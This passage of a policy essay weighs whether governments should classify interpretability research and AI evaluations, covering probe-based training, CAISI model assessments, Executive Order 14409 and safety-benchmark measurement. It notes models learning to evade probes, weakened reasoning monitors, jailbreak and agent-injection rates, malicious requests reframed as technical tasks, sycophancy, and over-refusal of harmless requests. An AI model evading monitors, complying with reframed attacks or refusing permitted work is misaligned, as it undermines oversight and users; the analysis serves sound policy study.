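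This is a gain in usable capability. Scores on standard tests hardly moved, falling from 69.2 to 67.2 per cent in general knowledge and rising from 26.3 to 27.3 per cent in graduate-level science. The model made about 63 checkable claims per answer before and after training, so it did not achieve the result by saying less. But the system is far from reliable, as it caught 56 per cent of the fabrications and mishandled 42 per cent of those it caught. The same kind of automated checker also produced both the training labels and the final scores, so its errors could make the result look better than it is, although Prasad and colleagues audited samples by hand.

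Many safety researchers object to using probes this way. If training rewards a model for passing a lie detector, the model may learn to lie in a way the detector misses, and its developers lose an independent check. The Goodfire team tried to prevent this by running the probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so that training could affect the activity the probes measured only by changing what Gemma wrote. The reward probes worked about as well on the trained model as on the original.

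*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) tested the objection on a probe for harmfulness. It measured the chance that the probe would rate a harmful case above a harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. When training adjusted the model's weights directly to lower the probe's reading, accuracy fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates. A newly trained probe recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, so the information was still in the model. When the probe only supplied a reward for finished answers, accuracy stayed at 0.84 or above. However, this safer method, with a reward like Goodfire's, led models to refuse 14 to 20 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 2 to 10 per cent for the direct method.

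Retraining the probe repeatedly during training is more contentious. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, guessed in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that this would eventually produce models that no probe could read. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found instead that continuously updated probes made the model safer and left harmfulness detectable, though the model often gave empty or garbled answers instead of plain refusals. In the same experiments, a fixed probe could register complete success while the model still complied with harmful requests. Nanda's guess could still prove correct with longer training on stronger models.

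Nanda doubted that leading companies would soon train their best models this way, because changing their training software would be a nuisance, though a commenter thought the change would take a few days. Nanda also doubted that a laboratory would pay an outside firm more than about $25 million for such methods, since it could rediscover them for a similar sum. If that is roughly right, keeping the methods secret would not delay a well-funded rival for long.

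### Steering behaviour directly

Researchers can also steer a model without retraining it. For example, while the model answers, they can strengthen the internal pattern that accompanies honesty. Knowing about such patterns can also help people weaken a model's safeguards.

*Representation Engineering* (2023), which developed methods of this kind, ends with a form on which the researchers assess how their work affects safety and capabilities. They wrote that the work does not improve general capabilities "in any broad way", because the underlying model is fixed "and has its behavior nudged". When asked how the work might do harm, they suggested that people might worry less about deceptive AI and race harder to build AI.

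Their answer is reasonable for peak capability, since nudging a fixed model teaches it nothing new, but it is less informative about usable capability. The researchers describe their aim as reading and controlling an AI system's "mind", and an operator who can do that has a more dependable system. The US government's plan to fund interpretability for defence suggests that officials see the military value. The form lists "executing clear instructions" and "helpfulness", but only as two of nineteen general goals the work might advance, so researchers who fill it in in good faith can easily overlook the gain in dependability, which an army would care about most.

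### The debate over publishing

H3 and Hyena appeared while safety researchers were arguing about whether to publish interpretability work. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, described three ways it could speed up capabilities research. A finding might improve a model directly, a finding might inspire someone else's improvement, or interpretability tools might let engineers test changes faster. They knew of no direct improvements and only two papers with improvements that interpretability had inspired, both of which cited the work on induction heads. But they expected better tools to help safety and capabilities in proportion, so the scarcity of examples might only mean that interpretability was not yet useful for either.

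They recommended showing risky work to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. They advised the most caution with fundamental insights into how networks operate, and less with detection methods such as probes. Within three years Goodfire had turned probes into a training method, so even specialists trying to sort their own field by risk had trouble predicting its uses.

The researchers they consulted disagreed. Lucius Bushnaq thought that real alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training. Such understanding would probably also allow large capability gains, so he wanted labs to set up confidentiality agreements before they needed them. Nanda opposed secrecy because the field was still bad at interpretability and needed many more people, including academics who cared mainly about capabilities.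 Stephen Casper pointed out that making a model more interpretable often makes it perform worse, and that RLHF was "currently changing the world" while interpretability might not matter much either way. He also argued that when work is too dangerous to publish, researchers should often avoid it rather than do it in secret.

Laboratories have since published a great deal of interpretability research. Anthropic's *Research* page listed 35 interpretability posts in December 2026. In *Circuits Updates* (2025), Anthropic shared preliminary findings and asked readers to treat them like remarks at a lab meeting. Goodfire described its fabrication method in detail while selling a platform for designing models. Outsiders cannot tell what these companies hold back, but none of them treats the whole field as secret.

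The research itself has also changed. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explained on 3 December that Anthropic's team had shifted from trying to understand networks completely to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Nanda's team announced a similar change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Fewer people at these laboratories now pursue complete understanding, so the breakthrough Bushnaq feared is probably further off, but tools that could quickly be used in products get more attention.

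### How the gains compare with those of human feedback

Training on human feedback made people prefer a small model's outputs to those of a model over a hundred times larger, and it helped make ChatGPT a mass product. The best-documented gains from interpretability are small by comparison. One small model needed a fifth less training computation, and a medium-sized model produced fewer fabrications, but other methods contributed to both results. Companies could be using interpretability in training without announcing it, but Nanda, who would be well placed to know, wrote in early 2026 that nobody had really shown an important use of model internals yet, except in probes that detect misuse.

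Interpretability seems to be becoming more valuable for safety. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a human or automated monitor to read. Probes could partly make up for this. In the sharing formula, *d* is growing for monitoring methods while *m* remains small, so the case for publishing them is stronger than it was in 2023. An insight that made training much cheaper would have a far larger *m*, even if it came from the same team.

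## Evaluations as training tools and as intelligence about national capability

A rival can use a published evaluation's tasks and grader to train its own models, and it can learn from the results what another country's models can do and how to attack them. A government can often release the tasks and grader without the results, or the results without the tasks and grader, so classifying all evaluations in full would hide a good deal that is safe to publish.

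### Turning a test into a training exercise

The reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero needed hard problems and a program to score the answers. Any test with an automatic grader supplies both.

ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, would suit this well. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing unit, used it in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). For each of 41 flaws, the model receives a vulnerable version of V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, along with the patch that fixed the flaw. It then writes the most powerful attack it can. The grader checks for 16 signs of progress, which range from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses.

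Without the partial marks, a weak model would score zero on every attempt and learn nothing. Suppose four attempts at one flaw earn 0, 2, 2 and 8 marks. The average is 3, so training would favour the last attempt even though it fails as an attack, and the model could improve from there.

A model trained on only 41 tasks might just memorise the solutions. But a rival could build more tasks in the same format, since public software has many other flaws with published patches. The rival could also reverse the scoring of a refusal test, so that training on it removes refusals.

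Training on a test ruins it as a measurement, so CAISI keeps some of its tests private. In one of these, PortBench, a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and hidden checks test whether the new version works. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), scored 75.3 per cent on a public software test and 41.7 per cent on PortBench. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 89.6 and 80.1 per cent. The gap between the models is wider on PortBench, which may be because Z.ai trained its model towards the public test, or because PortBench is harder and so separates strong models from weaker ones.

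### Finding ability that ordinary use misses

Elicitation improves results without any retraining. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 three sets of competition mathematics problems, it used a prompt from Z.ai containing only instructions to give an explanation, an exact answer and the model's confidence in that answer. Without the prompt, scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8 per cent on one set, where a drop of that size would mean 7 to 12 wrong answers in every 100 instead of about 2.

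In this case the developer knew the trick and the testers might have missed it. Outsiders can also find tricks that a developer has not used, as they did with "think step by step". Tools and computing budgets also affect test results. CAISI's scores on the public software test tend to be lower than other testers', and CAISI thinks the likely reasons are differences in the prompt, the agent software and the amount of text the model may process.

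Elicitation methods raise usable capability more directly than anything else in an evaluation, but many are easy to rediscover. Z.ai has already published its prompt, so keeping it secret would achieve nothing. However, an elaborate system for directing hundreds of attempts at a cyberattack might take a rival months to reproduce.

### What a score, a report and a set of questions give away

If a government tests a model that its own army uses and publishes one overall score, an enemy learns roughly how strong the model is but almost nothing about how to match it. The enemy could often learn as much by buying access to the commercial version. Hacking scores are a partial exception, because CAISI measured American models' hacking ability with some of their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. Its figure of 57.2 per cent for Mythos Preview on ExploitBench therefore reveals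 an ability that a foreign government would have trouble measuring itself.

A full report also shows where a model fails. In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack on ExploitBench, while the best models achieved it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Moonshot's engineers can learn from this which stage of an attack their model cannot complete and how often American models can complete it.

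Reports on a model's defences are even more sensitive. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking questions, but it never refused when CAISI presented writing an attack as a technical task. Anyone who reads that learns how to phrase a request. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model in 2025 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for defeating safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. An enemy who learned that a model sorting an army's email had this weakness could send it such instructions by email.

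A finding like this played a part in the dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reports that Amazon's chief executive told White House officials that researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards.

Test questions about weapons can be dangerous even if no model answers them. A good question about making a pathogen identifies a step that stops people who lack expertise, and the grading guide lists what a useful answer contains. CAISI keeps its biology questions private. It reports how often a model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but does not grade whether the answers were correct. Outsiders cannot check the result, but that drawback is minor compared with the danger of publishing material that could teach people to make weapons.

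In the sharing formula, *m* is small for an overall score and large for the weapons questions. For a report, it can be anywhere in between, depending on whether the developer has fixed the weaknesses the report describes. A government could publish those findings after the fix, as software companies commonly do with security flaws.

### Reading a rival's capability from tests

The United States can test Chinese models without China's cooperation because companies such as DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot release their models' weights. CAISI downloads the weights and runs the models on its own cloud servers. It checks its set-up by reproducing some of the developer's published scores.

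CAISI then combines the results using item response theory, a method that exam designers developed to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together. The chance that a model succeeds at a task is

*p* = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ is the same function that turns reward scores into probabilities in RLHF. If θ equals δ, the chance is one half. CAISI converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. That gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should complete 93 per cent of tasks of a difficulty at which DeepSeek V4 completes half. To express the gap as time, CAISI looks for an older American model of similar ability. The closest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months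 earlier.

The reports trace several Chinese developers over ten months, including Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI tested in November 2025.

| Model | Published | Result | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | The best US model solved over 20 per cent more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model | NIST |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | 40 per cent on one hacking test, against 73.5 for GPT-5; slightly ahead of GPT-5 on one mathematics test | CAISI |
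| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind overall | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Level with a US model six months older overall, and four months older in hacking | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Reached step 17 of a 32-step network attack on average; the best US models reached 28.5 | UK AISI and CAISI |

These estimates depend heavily on the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek selected, V4 was about two months behind. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it did not pick unflattering ones after seeing the scores, but other reasonable choices could have produced a different estimate. The models now score similarly on mathematics. GLM-5.2 beat Mythos Preview on one of the three mathematics sets but scored about half as much as Mythos Preview on PortBench.

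Private rankings have the same problem. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), the entrepreneur Qi (2026) writes that a Kimi model fell from fourth in the world to twelfth when the ranking company Artificial Analysis changed its tests in October 2026, although the model itself had not changed. Qi thinks the new ranking is fairer because it includes more long and difficult tasks. UK AISI's results also vary with the type of test. The institute gives models both narrow hacking tasks and simulated networks that they must attack from beginning to end, and it found that open-weight models trailed by less on the narrow tasks (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with open-weight models, suspects that such models can look strong on a test and still lack some general ability.

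The Kimi K3 result is based on narrower evidence than the others. The testers could run only a few evaluations, and they estimated the model's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Kimi K3 completed that attack in one of ten attempts. This is evidence that it can take over a small, badly defended network once someone has given it access, but weak evidence about how it would perform against a military network.

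Most importantly, CAISI can test only the models that Chinese companies release. If the Chinese army kept a stronger model on its own computers, none of these tests would detect it. CAISI's superiors may also prefer results that show American models ahead. When the first report came out, the commerce secretary announced that "American AI dominates".

### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is the clearest case of a government making part of AI evaluation secret. The order concerns cybersecurity, and its classified test covers a model's hacking ability, not its alignment.

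The order, as published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmark. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, who is to consult other officials first. The phrase could mean setting the threshold, judging whether a particular model crosses it, or both. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

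Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose these partners. The public may have to wait longer for access. Under a final clause, nothing in the section authorises a requirement for developers to get a licence or permission before publishing or releasing a model.

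The Federation of American Scientists reads the order as giving both decisions to the NSA director. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that when one official sets a secret standard and applies it, no qualified outsider can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the process while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres have the advantage of taking no money from AI developers, but they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be better at finding technical errors than at resisting pressure from officials.

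Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that only part of the scheme is voluntary. A company can decline to hand over its model, but he said the NSA applies the label using a benchmark "you can’t see or contest" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). Hickok (2026) adds in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies.

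Hickok also states the main argument for secrecy, that an adversary who saw the benchmark could work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. If the tasks were public, a rival could also train on them, and a developer who wanted to avoid the label could train its model to fail them. None of these reasons requires hiding the threshold. The government could announce that the label applies to any model that can take over a typical company's network unaided, without revealing the tasks used to test for this. A published threshold would show an enemy roughly what worries American officials, but most hackers could guess that.

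Collecting the evidence in one place is also risky. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that concentrating sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. A spy might then be able to steal information about several companies' models by breaking into a single agency.

### How the administration has carried out the order

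Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. The White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director also would not name the participating companies, although the agency wanted access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

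CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still secret. A week earlier, Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026) had reported a lawsuit against federal agencies over it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project reached an agreement with the government that month in a Freedom of Information Act suit. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents anyway.

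Secrecy also spread to work that the order did not classify. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 still came out in July. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre, now called CAISSI, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

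Members of both parties objected. Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, valued the public comparisons of American and Chinese models and asked the White House to let the centre keep publishing where possible. Representative Khanna (2026), a Democrat, asked why the centre no longer reported on Chinese censorship and propaganda. Its 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking covered censorship, but its 2026 report on GLM-5.2 did not. Those results would have been among the safest to publish, because a list of topics on which a model repeats the Communist Party's views gives China nothing it doesn't already have.

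Even a US ally has lost some access to new American models. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until it had taken steps to secure American systems, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Two months earlier, the testers' institute had helped the United States test Kimi K3.

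### Deterrence and the missile gap

The argument for publishing results, even to an enemy, is that countries are more likely to fight when they disagree about who would win. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100 units to each, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. If the first country thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, it expects 60 from a war and will accept no less in a settlement. If the second thinks its own chance is 60 per cent, it will hold out for 50. These demands total 110, so no division of the 100 satisfies both. If good information led both to put the first country's chance at 55 per cent, they would demand 45 and 35, which leaves 20 to bargain over.

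AI could make such disagreements common, because aerial surveillance can't show what a model is able to do. Overestimating a rival is dangerous too, because a government might attack a data centre if it wrongly believed its rival was about to pull far ahead.

The United States made an expensive mistake of this kind around 1960. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about Soviet missile production, and Soviet secrecy left American analysts to guess at the numbers. A secret intelligence estimate in February 1960 projected that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961. The US Air Force, which wanted more weapons of its own, tended to argue for higher figures than the Army and Navy. Versions of the estimates reached senators and newspapers, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president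 that year on the "missile gap".

President Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed. Photographs from U-2 spy planes had shown no large deployment, but they covered only part of the Soviet Union, and he would not release them to settle the argument. Satellites soon photographed much more. In September 1961 a new secret estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, and the true number was probably about four. The United States was well ahead. It went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly because of the imaginary gap.

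Soviet secrecy caused the original error, and American secrecy helped to prolong it, because voters heard the alarming projections without seeing the evidence against them. Estimates of China's position in AI now vary almost as widely. Khanna's letter puts Chinese models potentially three to six months behind, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* relays an estimate from Mozilla. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gives the performance gap as about 3 per cent. CAISI's public reports show which tests produced its figure. Without those reports, a politician arguing for a larger or smaller programme can choose whichever estimate supports the argument.

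The end of the missile gap also shows that disclosure can be dangerous. In October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that American nuclear forces were far stronger than Soviet ones. That corrected the record but exposed Khrushchev's bluff, and many historians think this exposure was one of his reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the following year. Accurate information makes it easier for rivals to reach a bargain, but it can also lead the weaker side to gamble while it still has time to catch up.

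Deterrence requires only a rough idea of the other side's strength. An overall score is enough for that, while a list of unrepaired weaknesses might tempt an enemy to strike before they are fixed. The score also has to be credible. A government that announces its own results has the same reason to exaggerate that Khrushchev had, so a rival will believe them more readily if it can run the test itself. The United States can test China's open-weight models, but China has no such access to American models that remain on their developers' servers.

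Scores also go out of date much faster than counts of missile launchers. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out on 16 June 2026, but Kimi K3 had overtaken it at hacking a month later. A government that wanted its published results to deter anyone would have to test and publish every few months, including during the crisis.

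## Can safety gains be measured apart from capability gains?

A government that classified capability research but not safety research would need a way to tell the two apart. It could test a finished method by measuring a model's safety and capability before and after applying it. But the result would depend on how capability was measured, and the usual measures largely miss usable capability, which is what an army would want most.

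### Improving the balance

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, proposed judging safety research by its effect on the balance between safety and capability. In their example, a researcher wants to improve model A's score on a safety test. Model B scores higher than A on that test and the same on general capability, while model C scores higher on both. Model B is a clear improvement on A, but C may or may not be, because more capability can make a system safer by helping it avoid mistakes, or more dangerous by letting it do more damage if its goals or its user's goals are bad.

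They ask researchers to measure a method's effect on both a safety goal and a measure that tracks general capability, such as accuracy at recognising images. Their example is anomaly detection, which means identifying inputs unlike a model's training data. More accurate image models tend to do this better, so a researcher could raise the safety score just by building a more accurate model. Other methods improve anomaly detection with little change in accuracy, which makes them more like model B.

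Hendrycks and Mazeika thought that training on people's preferences could easily produce a model C, since people prefer smarter models. They split truthfulness into accuracy, which is a capability, and calibration and honesty, which they considered better targets for safety research.

Their basic standard allows some gain in capability as long as safety improves by more than it would have anyway. They add that more cautious researchers can aim for almost no gain in capability. A government worried about an enemy's army would care about this stricter standard, because a method can greatly improve the balance between safety and capability and still make the enemy's systems stronger.

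### Subtracting the safety that comes with capability

Suppose that across many models, 10 extra points of capability usually bring 8 extra points on a safety test. The part of a safety gain that a method can claim as its own is then

own gain = safety gain − 0.8 × capability gain

A model that gains 5 points of capability usually gains 4 points of safety as well. A method that adds 5 points of capability and 6 of safety therefore has an own gain of 6 − 4 = 2. Statisticians call this kind of remainder a residual. A method that adds 3 points of safety and no capability has an own gain of 3, so it contributes more to safety than the first method, even though its total safety gain is smaller.

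It would be a mistake to classify methods with small residuals and release those with large ones. A method that added 5 points of capability and 20 of safety would have a residual of 16, but releasing it would still give an enemy the 5 points of capability. Those points contribute to *m*, the military harm from sharing in the sharing formula, but the residual doesn't show them. The residual helps show whether a method deserves to be called safety research, but an official deciding on secrecy also needs the original capability gain.

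### Which safety benchmarks follow capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) measured how closely scores on common safety benchmarks follow capability. The title term means presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. For instance, a company might train a larger model and advertise its higher score on a truthfulness test as safety progress.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models and 27 base models on 12 capability benchmarks, ranging from school arithmetic to medical exam questions. After putting the benchmarks on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so this sum accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation among the chat models. They used it as each model's general capability score. Mixtral 8x22B, a large open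 model, scored 4.85, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the chat models by capability and by each safety benchmark, scoring every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer. They calculated the correlation between the two rankings and treated anything below 40 per cent as low. Identical rankings give 100 per cent, unrelated ones about 0, and opposite ones −100. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5 per cent on average, and the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5 per cent.

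| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 88.8 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2 |
| MT-Bench | Writing replies that suit human preferences | 78.7 |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 62.1 |
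| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike whatever their age, gender or race | 33.2 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −31.4 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ruthless behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −66.8 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5 |

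About half of the safety benchmarks followed capability closely. Researchers had used QuALITY and GPQA, which resemble ordinary exams, to study how people could supervise systems that know more than they do. WMDP is a knowledge test with the scoring reversed, so stronger models were bound to do worse on it. The sycophancy result is more informative, because nothing in the scoring forces more capable models to flatter users more.

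The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of benchmark. A model that assigns a probability of 50 per cent to every yes-or-no answer and is right half the time has a calibration error of zero. So does a model that assigns 90 per cent and is right nine times in ten. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, is 0.25 for the first model and 0.09 for the second. Lower is better, so the second model scores better because it is right more often. Among the chat models, calibration error had a correlation of only 20 per cent with accuracy, compared with 95.5 per cent for the Brier score.

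These correlations compare different models, so they don't show how a particular method changes a model. MT-Bench scores correlate with capability across chat models, but those models had all had some training in following instructions, so the correlation is little help in working out what that training added. Human feedback, for instance, made GPT-3's answers much more popular without adding much to its knowledge. A benchmark that correlates with capability across models can still measure a method's separate effect if the tester keeps the underlying model the same. Ren and colleagues accept this for the Brier score but doubt that people will keep to such a rule once a benchmark becomes popular. A government could enforce the rule more easily than a research community can.

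The correlations could also help a government estimate *d*, the reduction in risk from sharing a method. Ren and colleagues argue that if a safety property improves as models get stronger, researchers should spend their effort elsewhere. By the same reasoning, an enemy's models will probably repeat fewer common misconceptions as they improve, even without help. If stronger models still tend to be more sycophantic, a method for reducing sycophancy would be more worth sharing.

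### Later studies of safety benchmarks

Studies from 2025 and 2026 support a single score for capability more than a single score for safety. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. Capability benchmarks labelled "reasoning" and those labelled "knowledge" ranked the models in a similar order. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked them differently, perhaps because a word like "bias" covers several distinct problems.

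They also found that accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like other bias tests did. Companies often report this score as their only bias result when they release a model. Ren and colleagues had found a correlation of 76.8 per cent between capability and scores on the version of BBQ in which the text supplies the answer.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used the *Safetywashing* data to compare benchmarks that do not correlate with capability. Most of them also correlated little with each other, apart from three jailbreak tests. This is a problem for the comparison of models A, B and C, which measures safety on a single axis. A method could make a model better at resisting jailbreaks but more sycophantic, and an official would have to decide which mattered more.

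The results for AI agents are less stable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety tests on up to 22 models. In one, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and labels each record safe or unsafe. A program that labels every record unsafe gets 0.69 on the official score, higher than five of the 21 models tested. Another test, AgentHarm, counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incompetent model can look safe and then appear less safe as it becomes more competent.

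The number of models mattered too. With seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm seemed negatively correlated, at −0.64 on a scale from −1 to 1. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. The *Safetywashing* results for chat models are based on 26 models, so the moderate correlations are less secure than the very strong ones.

Wang and colleagues also did a version of the subtraction using ranks, removing the part of each safety score that two knowledge tests could predict and checking whether the remainder predicted anything else. For AgentHarm, the remainder had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks. Some agreement was likely, because AgentHarm and jailbreak tests both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. Even so, models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety between developers, which suggests that developers influence safety separately from knowledge.

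*PropensityBench* (2025) reported a correlation of only about 0.10 between capability and the tendency to behave safely. It measured capability by users' votes on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Ren and colleagues had used the same votes to measure alignment.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Perplexity is a very different measure of capability, since it depends only on how well a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed on 22 November that AI developers use it to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Developers would agree on limits based partly on perplexity and not cross them until they could better understand and monitor AI. Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).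 The proposal concerns the pace of development, but a classification rule would also need a measure of capability, and major developers already track perplexity.

Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI published the pre-training losses of 13 models, measured on text from its own codebase. Pre-training loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a perplexity of 20 corresponds to a loss of about 3.0. The losses fell about seven times as fast after early 2026 as they had from 2022 to 2025. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, so even the measurements needed for such a rule may be sensitive.

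Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. But developers calculate it for the base model, before post-training. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), objected on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it therefore misses reinforcement learning. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to write code and solve science problems, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. An official therefore could not separate safety from capability by stage of training.

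Kaplan's figures show that perplexity can be a poor guide to capability. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) ("Anthropic responds to the idea of an AI speed limit"), OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, a later reasoning model, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

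Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the gap from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with equal perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. Roughly half of the progress (uncertainty range 35 to 75 per cent) would therefore not have shown up in perplexity. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading closed models.

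Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki had already listed advances outside pre-training among four weaknesses of the proposal. Omitting these advances makes a pacing limit incomplete. The omission would be worse in a classification rule, because developers apply most alignment methods after pre-training and the rule would count those methods as adding no capability.

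The table shows the effect for the method that added 6 points of safety, giving its own gain under three yardsticks. The capability gains are invented, and for simplicity all three yardsticks use the same trend of 8 points of safety for every 10 of capability.

| Yardstick | Capability gain | Safety gain expected from capability | Own gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the base model | 0 | 0 | 6 |
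| A mixture of capability benchmarks | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Users' votes | 10 | 8 | −2 |

The same method counts as pure safety research in the top row and as worse than useless for safety in the bottom row. Learning from human feedback would probably do well on the top two measures. It hardly changed GPT-4's average on multiple-choice exams, and most of the 12 capability benchmarks in *Safetywashing* are also multiple-choice. Users' votes are a closer measure of usable capability, because people write requests in their own words and judge the answers.

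People with a stake in the outcome would also choose the measure that suits them. A company that wanted to publish a method could report perplexity, while an agency that wanted to keep it secret could cite users' votes. Developers could even manipulate the result. Larsen and colleagues observe that a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to catch a trick that crude but worry about subtler ones. A government would at least have to choose the tests before it saw the method and keep some of them private.

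### What a classification officer could decide

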